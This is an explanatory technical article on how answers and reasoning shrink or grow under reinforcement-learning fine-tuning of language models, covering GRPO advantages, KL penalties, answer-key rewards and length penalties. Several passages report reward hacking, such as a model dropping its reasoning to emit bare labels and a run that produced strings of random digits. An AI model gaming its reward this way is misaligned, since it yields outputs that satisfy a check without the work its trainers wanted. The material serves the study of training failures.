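# Answer-length collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

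## Training against an answer key, and what length collapse means

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. When a question has a short known answer, the scoring program can be little more than an answer key and a string comparison. Nobody has to rate the responses or train a second model to rate them, but most of what the model writes is not scored. Early in such a run, a model may write several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) before it answers, and by the end it may write almost nothing but the answer.

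*Length collapse* is a harmful shortening of a model's answers during reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. Most of the possible problems are visible in a single training step.

### One training step

Suppose a model is being trained on the question "Which river flows through Budapest?", with "Danube" as the reference answer. The model is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The trainer samples eight complete responses from it, each called a *rollout*. Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current policy or from one only a few updates old. A rollout normally opens with *reasoning*, which is everything the model writes before its *final answer*. The final answer goes in an agreed place, such as between two tags, so that a program can find it. *Response length* is the total number of tokens in the reasoning and the final answer.

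The program extracts the final answer and normalises it, typically by lowercasing it and removing punctuation and articles. An *exact-match reward* is 1 if the result is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The program might score eight invented rollouts as follows.

| Final answer | After normalisation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | danube | 1 | +1.29 |
| The Danube | danube | 1 | +1.29 |
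| danube. | danube | 1 | +1.29 |
| Danube River | danube river | 0 | −0.77 |
| the River Danube | river danube | 0 | −0.77 |
| Danube (Duna) | danube duna | 0 | −0.77 |
| Tisza | tisza | 0 | −0.77 |
| Rhine | rhine | 0 | −0.77 |

Three of the five zeros name the right river. (F1, a matching rule that gives partial credit for shared words, would give those three something.)

The last column comes from GRPO, group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

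$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484. With rewards of 0 and 1, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Correct rollouts therefore get larger values when they are rarer, and a single one among eight would get +2.65. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal about the answer. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned reward model, with 64 rollouts per question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the version relevant to answer keys, in which an automatic checker gives rewards of 0 or 1.

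The update then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it, both the reasoning tokens and the word "Danube". The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change any token's probability.

The advantage is calculated without regard to length. A rollout with 400 tokens of reasoning and a rollout with none get the same +1.29 if both end in "Danube". But the update reinforces whatever the correct rollouts have in common, so if the correct ones in a group happen to be mostly short, it makes short rollouts more likely as well as correct ones. The way the loss averages over tokens can also bias length.

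### The KL penalty

One more term in the objective holds the policy back. *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as; it is zero when the two give every token the same probability. GRPO subtracts a multiple of it from the objective. For each sampled token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates it as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

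where $\pi_\theta$ is the token's probability under the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its probability under the starting model. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the estimate is 0.19. The coefficient in that work was 0.04, so the cost is small.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token. PPO maximises the sum of these rewards over the response, so the penalty is applied more times in a longer response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that this may implicitly penalise length and keep responses from growing. GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss and leaves the reward unchanged. In both algorithms, the penalty somewhat discourages every departure from the starting model, including dropping the reasoning, but it doesn't specifically protect reasoning.

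### Two drifts

A report that "the answers got shorter" can mean two things. The final answer may lose words, as when "the River Danube" becomes "Danube", or the response may lose its reasoning while the final answer stays the same. The first change removes a few tokens and the second removes hundreds or thousands, so a plot of response length will barely show the final answer shrinking.

Few experiments measure the length of the final answer separately from the rest of the response. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) did, for Qwen2.5-7B trained by PPO to answer questions with a search tool. Over the first 250 steps, the mean answer length was 2.42 under an exact-match reward and 2.85 under F1. These averages do not show whether answers got shorter during either run. The exact-match model scored better on validation questions by both measures. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared the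 same rewards on Qwen-2.5-7B-Base and found that the exact-match model gave shorter responses and worse test results. It measured the length of the whole response, so the length findings are not directly comparable, but the two papers do disagree about which reward gives better accuracy.

Final answers can also grow. In *SanSi* (2026), the reward often treated an answer with one extra word as the same option as the shorter answer, so the shorter one gained no advantage. Answers lengthened from 2.6 to 3.6 words on average, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the key had "Dr. Socrates". Under another version of the reward, they reached 5.5 words and exact match fell from 32.5 to 9.6, but a separate grader judged 37.5% of the answers correct, compared with 37.0% before training. The drop in exact match reflected a change in the form of the answers rather than their correctness, which is a good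 reason not to use exact match as both the reward and the only test of the result.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a run in which a model lost its reasoning. A Qwen3 model was trained with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, to pick the better of two research ideas, and the reward covered only the final label and the format. Near step 24,000, the responses suddenly became very long and the reward dropped sharply. The length then fell to 9 tokens, enough for the required format and the label, and stayed there while the reward climbed back to about its earlier level.

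### When shortening counts as collapse

Length collapse is a sustained fall in answer length toward the minimum the reward requires, *with a loss of something the trainer wanted*, such as accuracy on questions outside the training set or reasoning that a person can check.

The forecasting run shows why the definition needs its second half. If the trainer wanted only labels, and accuracy held up on new pairs of ideas, the policy had learned to produce the labels with far fewer tokens. But if the trainer wanted reasons for preferring one idea, the run failed, because the policy stopped giving them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* takes the second view and calls the outcome reward hacking.

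The two outcomes are easier to tell apart in experiments with mathematics problems. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B with plain GRPO. Its responses on the AIME 2024 competition problems shortened from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, but this was not a collapse, because accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. They also compared several *length penalties*, which are reward terms that favour shorter responses. On the MATH500 problem set, after 800 steps, one penalty from earlier work left the model at 1,265 tokens and 60.5% accuracy. A hard cap of 4,000 tokens during training left it at 1,438 tokens and 86.5%, close to the 87.2% that plain GRPO reached with 5,788 tokens. The two models with shorter responses therefore differed by 26 percentage points in accuracy, although their responses were similar in length.

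The capped model had its own loss, in a different place: 32.5% on AIME 2024, against 41.0% for plain GRPO. A trainer who looked only at MATH500 would have missed it. (These runs had explicit pressure toward brevity, so they are evidence about what shortening can cost and not about whether an answer key causes it.)

### Over-optimization

To detect such a loss, a trainer needs two measures. The *proxy reward* is the reward used in training, here the exact match. The *reference measure* is a separate measure of what the trainer wants and is not used in training. *Over-optimization* is continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop improving the reference measure. Some authors use the term only once the reference measure falls. Over-optimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

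Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses. From these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies against the proxies by PPO, with the KL penalty set to zero in most runs. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score for reinforcement learning as

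$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain over the starting policy is $\beta d^*$. At twice that distance, about 39% of the gain is lost, and at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance, all of it is. Gao and colleagues also report that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when no penalty applies, so $d$ grows about in proportion to steps. A run twice as long as the best length would therefore lose a good part of its gain but still beat no training. The formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding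 may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

The same curve was later found to fit methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Increasing $K$ therefore helps only until it reaches roughly $\log M$. They tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, and left policy training to future work.

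None of these curves should be applied to an answer key. Gao and colleagues fitted theirs to learned reward models, whose errors come from limited data and get worse on responses unlike that data. A string comparison does not degrade this way, and returns the same result for "danube" at step 10 and at step 10,000. The weakness of an answer key is that it checks so little of the response. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that rewarding checkable final answers while ignoring the steps leaves a gap between the reward and a faithful process.

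The practice of tracking two measures, the reward and a separate reference measure, still carries over to training against an answer key. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training against a fixed automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong responses, and derives conditions under which the average reward rises while correctness falls. In one of its examples, inductive reasoning, a model should state a general rule but often just lists the label of each example, and the checker accepts the list. No known formula gives the KL divergence at which an exact-match run goes wrong, so the reference measure has to come from the run itself.

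### The opposite drift

Researchers who trained models on human preferences had earlier met the opposite problem, *length inflation*, in which responses get longer without getting better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B by PPO against learned reward models on three datasets. Mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (long answers to open questions), from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on the RLCD dialogue dataset.

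To measure how much of the higher reward was due to length, "A Long Way to Go" sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. On WebGPT only 2% of the gain remained. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on the technical questions, so length accounted for less of the gain there. The paper then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges were language models, which may also favour long answers.

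Tripling the KL coefficient in these experiments reduced the mean length on WebGPT from 230 to 120 tokens, but on RLCD the mean was 97 tokens, close to the standard run's 94. A KL penalty can keep length near its starting value, but it does not do so reliably.

Newer models still show the effect. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, by GRPO against a learned reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, mean length doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. Results from their own method suggest that the gain didn't require the extra length. That method multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer relative to its group, and it reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. Under plain GRPO, the smaller Qwen3-4B's responses on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score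 fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

Whether responses get shorter or longer therefore depends on the reward. The cleanest evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), which varied the reward within one training setup. With plain GRPO on the outcome reward, response length fell to nearly zero. The full method, which added a score for the reasoning steps and a length penalty, kept length in a narrow band. Removing the penalty made length grow without limit.

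Outcome rewards do not always drive response length close to zero, however. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), GRPO kept responses to programming problems at about 5,300 tokens. The runs that collapsed used the model's own certainty as the reward. Their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, because shorter responses scored as more certain regardless of the problem's difficulty.

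## Checking whether the reward favours short answers

The reward is the easiest part of a run to check because it is usually a short program that a trainer can run on a few hand-written responses before training starts. The reward can favour short answers if its matching rule lowers the score for each extra word in the final answer, or if it contains a separate term for length.

### What one extra word costs

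Suppose the reference answer is "Dr. Socrates", the title of a 1935 film, and the policy answers "Dr. Socrates (1935)". Strict exact match gives 0, because normalisation removes the brackets but leaves the year. Token F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. Two of the answer's three words match and no reference word is missing, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. Containment gives 1, because it checks only whether the reference appears as an unbroken run of words in the answer. A language model judge's score depends on its instructions. The last column below follows the grading instructions in *SanSi*.

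| Final answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Socrates | 1 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| Dr. Socrates (1935) | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | correct |
| Dr. Socrates, a 1935 film | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | correct |
| Socrates | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | partial |
| Dr. Socrates or Dr. Kildare | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | hedged |

If an answer contains all $G$ words of the reference and $k$ other words, its F1 is $2G/(2G+k)$. One extra word therefore lowers the reward by a third when the reference has one word, by a fifth when it has two, and by an eleventh when it has five.

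Even so, exact match and F1 push the final answer toward the form of the answer key, which shortens answers only if the key is terser than what the model writes to begin with. If the first $n$ words of an answer are certain to be right and the reference has one more word at the end with probability $q$, then under exact match, including that word earns $q$ on average and leaving it out earns $1-q$. Under F1, a wrong guess in either direction lowers the score by the same $1/(2n+1)$. Under both rules, including the word gives the higher expected reward when $q$ is above one half. A trainer can check whether the key is terser by comparing the average word count of the references with that of the starting model's answers.

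Under a containment reward, by contrast, an answer that includes the doubtful word always scores, so the policy should never leave the word out. For the same reason, it should add a second and a third candidate answer.

GRPO then rescales these differences. For example, a group of eight rollouts might contain three that answer "Dr. Socrates", one that adds the year, and four that name a film sharing no word with the reference. Their advantages are as follows.

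| Final answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Socrates (three rollouts) | +1.29 | +1.10 | +1.00 |
| Dr. Socrates (1935) | −0.77 | +0.68 | +1.00 |
| Wrong film (four rollouts) | −0.77 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

Exact match pushes the policy away from the year as hard as it pushes it away from a wrong film. F1 still reinforces the answer with the year, only less than the bare title. But suppose the policy improves until all eight rollouts name the right film and four of them add the year. The F1 rewards are now 1 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are +1 and −1, which are exactly the values that exact match would give. F1 is gentler than exact match only while the group still contains real errors. (Under containment, all eight rollouts would get 1 and the group would provide no signal.)

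Machine translation had to deal with the temptation to write too little much earlier. BLEU, the metric that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, is built on precision: the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in a reference translation. Precision alone is easy to win with a very short output. "Socrates" has perfect precision against "Dr. Socrates". BLEU therefore multiplies the score by a brevity penalty, which is 1 when the output is longer than the reference and otherwise

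$$e^{\,1 - r/c}$$

for a reference of length $r$ and an output of length $c$. One word against two gives $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. BLEU applies the penalty to the total length of a test corpus, so one short sentence does little harm. In F1, recall does the same job. A home-made reward that counts only precision, such as the share of a response's claims that check out, brings the old weakness back, because a response with one safe claim gets full marks.

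### Judges

A judge can distinguish added detail from a hedge, which none of the string rules can do reliably. How it treats padding depends on its instructions. The grader in *SanSi* should accept extra words that only add detail, such as a date. In *Read Before You Use*, Kim, Min and Jung (2026) trained vision-language models to answer questions from stored images and text, with a reward based partly on a judge's score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The judge's rubric gives 0.75 to an answer that has all the correct information but also unnecessary "fluff", so "Dr. Socrates (1935)" might get 1 or 0.75, depending on whether the judge classified the year as fluff.

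*SanSi* describes three checks on its judge that a trainer could copy. The judge accepted all 9,144 answers that matched the reference exactly, and it rejected all 499 answers that the researchers had moved to a different question. When they reworded the instructions and graded 500 answers again, 97.4% got the same label. None of these checks measures how much an extra word lowers the score. To measure that, a trainer needs to score pairs of answers that differ only in padding, several times each. Using a judge also doesn't prevent collapse by itself, since one model trained against a judge ended up giving single-token answers.

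### The reasoning has no price of its own

All four rules, as described so far, score only the extracted final answer, so the length of the reasoning does not affect the reward. An easy way to confirm this for a given program is to delete the reasoning from a few responses, keep the answer and its tags, and score them again. If the scores stay the same, the reward neither penalises nor encourages reasoning directly.

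Telling the model in the prompt to reason does not make the reward score its reasoning. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions with a simulated search engine. The prompt told the model that it must reason inside a pair of tags whenever it got new information, but the reward scored only the answer. It had no term for format because the responses were consistently well formed without one. Under such a reward, only indirect pressures determine whether the model keeps reasoning. A separate reward for the quality of the reasoning would make it count directly, and is better considered as a repair.

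### Rewards that let answers grow

In the *SanSi* experiment, the reward could not tell a short form of an answer from a longer one, and answers grew while exact match fell. The reward came from a decision model, which takes a list of options and returns a probability for each without writing any text. The researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B by GRPO for 400 steps on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that mostly require combining facts from several paragraphs. For each question, they sampled eight answers, gave the distinct ones to the decision model as options, and used the probability it assigned to each answer as that answer's reward. Training never used the reference answers.

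Before scoring, the program merged answers that had an F1 of at least 0.8 with each other, so adding one word to an answer of two or more words did not change its reward. For example, "Dr. Socrates" and "Dr. Socrates (1935)" have an F1 of exactly 0.8, so the program treated them as one option with one reward. A one-word answer has an F1 of only 0.67 with the same answer plus one word, so the program kept those separate.

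The decision model runs the same layers repeatedly. In separate training runs, the researchers read its probabilities after one, two, four or eight loops. More loops improved its judgements. The figures for each trained version are averages over three seeds.

| Reward | Words per answer | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Graded correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.6 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
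| One loop | 5.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 37.5 |
| Two loops | 4.3 | 19.6 | 39.5 | 46.0 |
| Four loops | 3.9 | 29.4 | 45.8 | 51.1 |
| Eight loops | 3.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 | 52.1 |

The eight-loop row would mislead a trainer less noticeably than the one-loop row, where exact match falls steeply. With eight loops, exact match ends where it started, so the run seems to have achieved nothing, but the share of answers graded correct rises by 15 points. F1 rises by about half as much. The extra words were mostly harmless. With the eight-loop reward, 17.5% of answers contained the reference and something more, up from 2.0% before training, and the grader accepted 95.6% of these. Lists of guesses made up at most 0.7% of answers under any of the rewards.

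Merging explains why nothing stopped the policy from adding years, but not why it began to add them or why the one-loop reward doubled answer length. The weaker judge may have scored longer forms higher, but the experiment did not test that.

Sun and colleagues report in *ZeroSearch* that, in preliminary experiments, an exact-match reward often led the policy to write excessively long answers to raise the chance of including the correct one. They therefore switched to an F1 reward and used it for all the reinforcement-learning methods they compared.

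This is puzzling because such padding can never increase the reward under strict exact match. The paper's evaluation uses the strict definition, which counts a prediction only if its normalised form equals a reference. But the behaviour it describes is what a containment check, which only requires the answer to contain a reference, would produce. The reward in those early runs may have been looser than its name suggests, or the long answers may have had another cause. Either way, a reward's name is poor evidence of what it does, so a padded answer is one of the first inputs to test it on.

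### A penalty tied to the length of the reference

The other way to favour short answers is to say so in the reward. Kim and colleagues add a penalty to their judge's score that depends on the number of words in the answer, $L$, and in the reference, $G$:

$$-\frac{1}{2}\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ L-2G)}{2G}\right)$$

For a three-word reference, the penalty is zero for a six-word answer, 0.25 for nine words, and 0.5 for twelve words or more. A fully correct twelve-word answer therefore gets the same reward as a half-right six-word answer.

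This design is fairly safe because the penalty is flat below twice the reference length. Shortening an answer further gains nothing, so the penalty cannot push it down to a word or two unless the reference is that short. But the penalty is harsh when the reference is short. If the reference is "Danube", the answer "It is the Danube" has four words and loses the full half point.

The word count also needs to cover only the final answer. If a trainer applied the formula to the whole response, including its reasoning, nearly every rollout would exceed twelve words and lose the same 0.5, which would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But a rollout that skipped the reasoning and answered in six words would score 0.5 higher than an equally correct rollout that included it.

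On test questions supplied with the relevant evidence, training with this reward alone raised accuracy from 62.9% to 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 62.4% to 73.7% for the 8B model. These gains come from the judge's score and the penalty together, so they are weak evidence of the penalty's own effect. The rubric also deducts for fluff, so an overlong answer could be penalised twice.

### Why a small penalty may not stay small

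Most length penalties for reasoning models count the whole response, and here the size of the coefficient can mislead. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are correct. Under a plain 0-or-1 reward, their advantages are zero. Now add a bonus of $\alpha(1 - L/L_{\max})$, where $L$ is the response's length in tokens and $L_{\max}$ the limit. The rewards differ only through this bonus, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels $\alpha$. What remains is

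$$A_i = \frac{\bar{L} - L_i}{\mathrm{std}(L)}$$

with $\bar{L}$ the group's mean length. A bonus of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.003 give the same advantages, and these are as large as the ones that separate right answers from wrong ones in a mixed group. If the responses differ by only a few tokens, the same thing happens.

So a lower coefficient weakens the pressure only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. As the policy improves and more groups become entirely correct, a growing share of the training signal depends only on length.

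Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for accuracy. In a second stage, they added a bonus for shorter responses, but only for prompts where all 32 rollouts were correct. Response length fell by 20% to 23% on five mathematics benchmarks, while average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 56.1%.

An earlier version of the bonus failed. It compared lengths within a group, giving the shortest response the full bonus and the longest none. Song and Zheng found that the model easily slipped into leaving its reasoning tags empty and guessing the answer, but they give no figures for this. Another formula they tried, as printed, gives its brevity bonus to wrong answers, which may be a misprint.

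Song and Zheng credit the improvement to basing the bonus on the maximum length instead of on the group. In an all-correct group, that change should make no difference mathematically, because both bonuses fall linearly with length and standardising turns either one into the formula above. The improvement may instead come from the small constant that training libraries commonly add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Song and Zheng's coefficient of 0.000002 is low enough for such a constant to shrink the advantages, and the constant would shrink them more under the maximum-length bonus, which varies less within a group. If that is right, a weaker signal preserved the reasoning, and an implementation with a different constant could give a different result.

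### A penalty that worked for about 40 steps

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, followed one penalty past the point where it helped. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it could already solve in two to six of eight attempts, with 16 rollouts per problem. A wrong response got 0 and a correct one got

$$1 - 0.2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}\right)$$

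where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct responses to the same problem. A correct response of average length gets 0.9. No correct response gets less than 0.8, so a wrong one can never score higher. Accuracy nevertheless began to fall after about 40 steps.

The proposed remedy, GRPO-λ, ranks the problems in each batch by the share of rollouts that are correct. The top 20% get the reward with the length penalty, and the rest get a plain reward of 0 or 1. Accuracy was still stable at 100 steps.

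| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | Mean accuracy, five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1 | 15,326 | 93.4 | 5,577 | 81.90 |
| Plain GRPO | 72.7 | 15,154 | 94.4 | 5,440 | 82.30 |
| Length penalty, fewer steps | 71.9 | 9,266 | 94.2 | 2,874 | 81.94 |
| Length penalty, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 32.1 | 2,037 | 86.0 | 507 | 68.48 |
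| GRPO-λ | 74.4 | 8,714 | 96.0 | 2,990 | 83.42 |

The collapsed model lost much more accuracy on hard problems than on easy ones. It lost 42 points on AIME 2024, but less than one point (95.4% to 94.6%) on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where its responses shrank from 2,370 tokens to 250. A trainer who tested only on easy problems would have concluded that the run had shortened answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

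GRPO-λ ranks the problems in each batch but sets no minimum standard, so a fifth of the batch gets the length penalty even if the policy is doing badly on all of it. Dai and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that penalising too large a share of the batch made accuracy hard to maintain, and that reasoning length collapsed quickly when the training problems were too easy. Their comparison covers one model and about 100 steps. It shows that GRPO-λ delays collapse by a factor of at least 2.5, but not whether it prevents collapse.

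The penalty that collapsed here has the same form as the one Arora and Zanette (2025) proposed in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. They trained two open-weight reasoning models with it and reported large reductions in length with most of the accuracy preserved, using the coefficient to control the size of the reduction. The two papers need not conflict, because the run with fewer steps in the table above gave a similar result, cutting average length to 55% of its starting value with no loss in mean accuracy. I would therefore not blame the formula alone. A length penalty can shorten answers with little loss of accuracy while there is padding to remove, but it continues to favour shorter answers after the padding is gone.

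### Penalties on wrong answers

In the designs of Dai and colleagues and of Arora and Zanette, length affects the reward only when the answer is right. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, argue that this restriction is necessary but not sufficient. They trained Qwen3-1.7B by GRPO for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. In every run, correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. They varied $\beta$, the weight of a length term on wrong answers. The table gives the results on MATH-500 at the end of training and the step at which they mark the start of a collapse.

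| Run | Accuracy (%) | Mean tokens | Collapse begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8 | 5,553 | – |
| β = 0, one seed | 84.4 | 2,255 | none |
| β = 0, another seed | 59.6 | 591 | step 600 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8 | 901 | step 600 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8 | 991 | step 800 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2 | 1,453 | step 1,000 |

Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sharp boundary because every run with $\beta$ above zero collapsed, even at 0.01. But one of the two runs without this term collapsed just as early, and among the runs with it, the one with the smallest weight collapsed first. If every run had an even chance of collapsing regardless of $\beta$, all three runs with the term would still collapse one time in eight. Their wider comparison of 11 reward designs gives the claim some more support. They report that runs with continuous length penalties on wrong answers collapsed consistently, while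 the other designs were largely stable. Even the stable run lost 4.4 points by the end, mostly in the last 200 steps.

More seriously, their explanation conflicts with the reward they print for these runs. They assume that a wrong answer gets $-\beta\ell$, where $\ell$ is its length, so shorter wrong answers score higher. The printed reward for a wrong answer is $-\beta(1 - \ell/L)$, where $L$ is the token limit. This rises with length, from almost $-\beta$ for a very short answer to zero for one at the limit, which should make wrong answers longer. Either the formula contains a sign error or the explanation does not apply to the experiment.

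Lee and colleagues also overstate the danger when they say that the advantages diverge to infinity if all the answers in a group are wrong and nearly equal in length. In a group of $G$ rollouts, no standardised advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.9 for 16 rollouts. With two rollouts the advantages are always +1 and −1, as the paper's proof sketch states. The length penalty is still a real fault, because it makes training reinforce the shortest wrong answer in a group that would give no training signal under a plain 0-or-1 reward. It does so at full strength even when the lengths differ by only one token.

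Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, gives wrong answers no length term. For a correct answer it measures length against a budget, $B$, that follows the running average length of correct answers, and it lowers the weight of the bonus when accuracy drops. The bonus is proportional to

$$g(x) = \frac{\log(1 + 5(1-x))}{\log 6}, \qquad x = \ell/B$$

which is 0 at the budget, 0.70 at half of it and 1 at zero length. Most of the reward therefore comes from the first half of the cut, and going from half the budget to nothing adds only 0.30. They report 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with accuracy close to the starting model's. The budget does fall as answers get shorter, however, so the target keeps moving down, and the method relies on the accuracy check to stop it.

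### A length reward that ended at the maximum

Training with a reward for short responses can still produce the longest ones possible. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an informal run meant to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the difference between the response's length and 20 characters, and did not depend on content. Within the first 1% of the dataset, every response had become a string of random numbers that reached the 256-token limit.

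These responses scored very badly on the reward. If each token was a single digit, every response had 256 characters and a reward of −236. All eight rollouts in a group then had the same reward, so their advantages were zero and nothing pushed the policy back towards shorter responses. A single shorter rollout would have received a large positive advantage, but the policy no longer produced any. The post does not establish why the responses grew.

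The KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) was the only part of the objective that still had an effect. KL divergence had risen sharply as the responses became repetitive. It then dropped to about 0.05 and stayed there, while the reward remained flat. The post's suggested remedies include a stronger KL penalty, a judge that marks down incoherent text, and a lower token limit, which would make 20 coherent characters easier to reach.

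## Estimating before training whether length will fall

A reward with no length term can still shorten responses if the model's short responses score better than its long ones. A trainer can check this by sampling the starting model and comparing the lengths of its right and wrong answers, which takes a few thousand rollouts and no training. The comparison shows whether length is likely to rise or fall in the first training steps, but it does not reliably predict how large the change will be.

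### Why shortening is easy to learn

A language model ends a response by choosing an end token, which it can do at any position. Good reasoning needs different words for a geometry problem than for a question about rivers, but the end token is the same for both, so an update that makes stopping more likely on one prompt can easily do the same on others. Small changes in the end token's probability also have large effects on length. If a model stopped with a fixed probability of 0.002 at each token, its responses would average 500 tokens, and at 0.004 they would average 250. Real models mostly stop after giving an answer, not at random, but they can similarly shorten responses by opening with the final answer instead of the first line of reasoning.

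*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which reasoning grew longer as the reward for a correct answer fell relative to the reward for a wrong one. The paper's interpretation is that this ratio determines how confident the model must be before it stops reasoning and risks an answer. Plain GRPO standardises rewards, so when the reward has only two values, 1 and 0 give the same advantages as 1 and −10. A trainer therefore can't discourage hasty guesses by penalising wrong answers more heavily.

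Extra text can also lose the reward in ways other than breaking an exact match. While reasoning, the model may hit the token limit, omit a closing tag, or replace a good answer with a bad one. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) takes the last boxed expression as the final answer, so a model that boxes the right result and then boxes a different one gets no reward. If each sentence had a 0.5% chance of causing such an error, a 40-sentence response would lose an otherwise correct answer 18% of the time.

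*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) added a length reward to offset PPO's per-token KL penalty, which disfavors longer responses. Its models then consistently wrote longer, more detailed reasoning, whereas training without the reward worked only in some settings.

These pressures matter most when reasoning doesn't help. If a model needs to work through a problem to solve it, rollouts with reasoning succeed more often, so rewarding correct answers also reinforces the reasoning. If the model can answer at once, reasoning doesn't increase the reward, and even slight pressure towards shorter answers can eliminate it. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* reports near-zero response lengths under plain GRPO and attributes them to the policy learning to maximise the outcome reward without producing a reasoning trace.

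### The length gap

The *length gap* is the mean length of correct rollouts minus the mean length of wrong ones. A simple model of training shows why it matters. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every response $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

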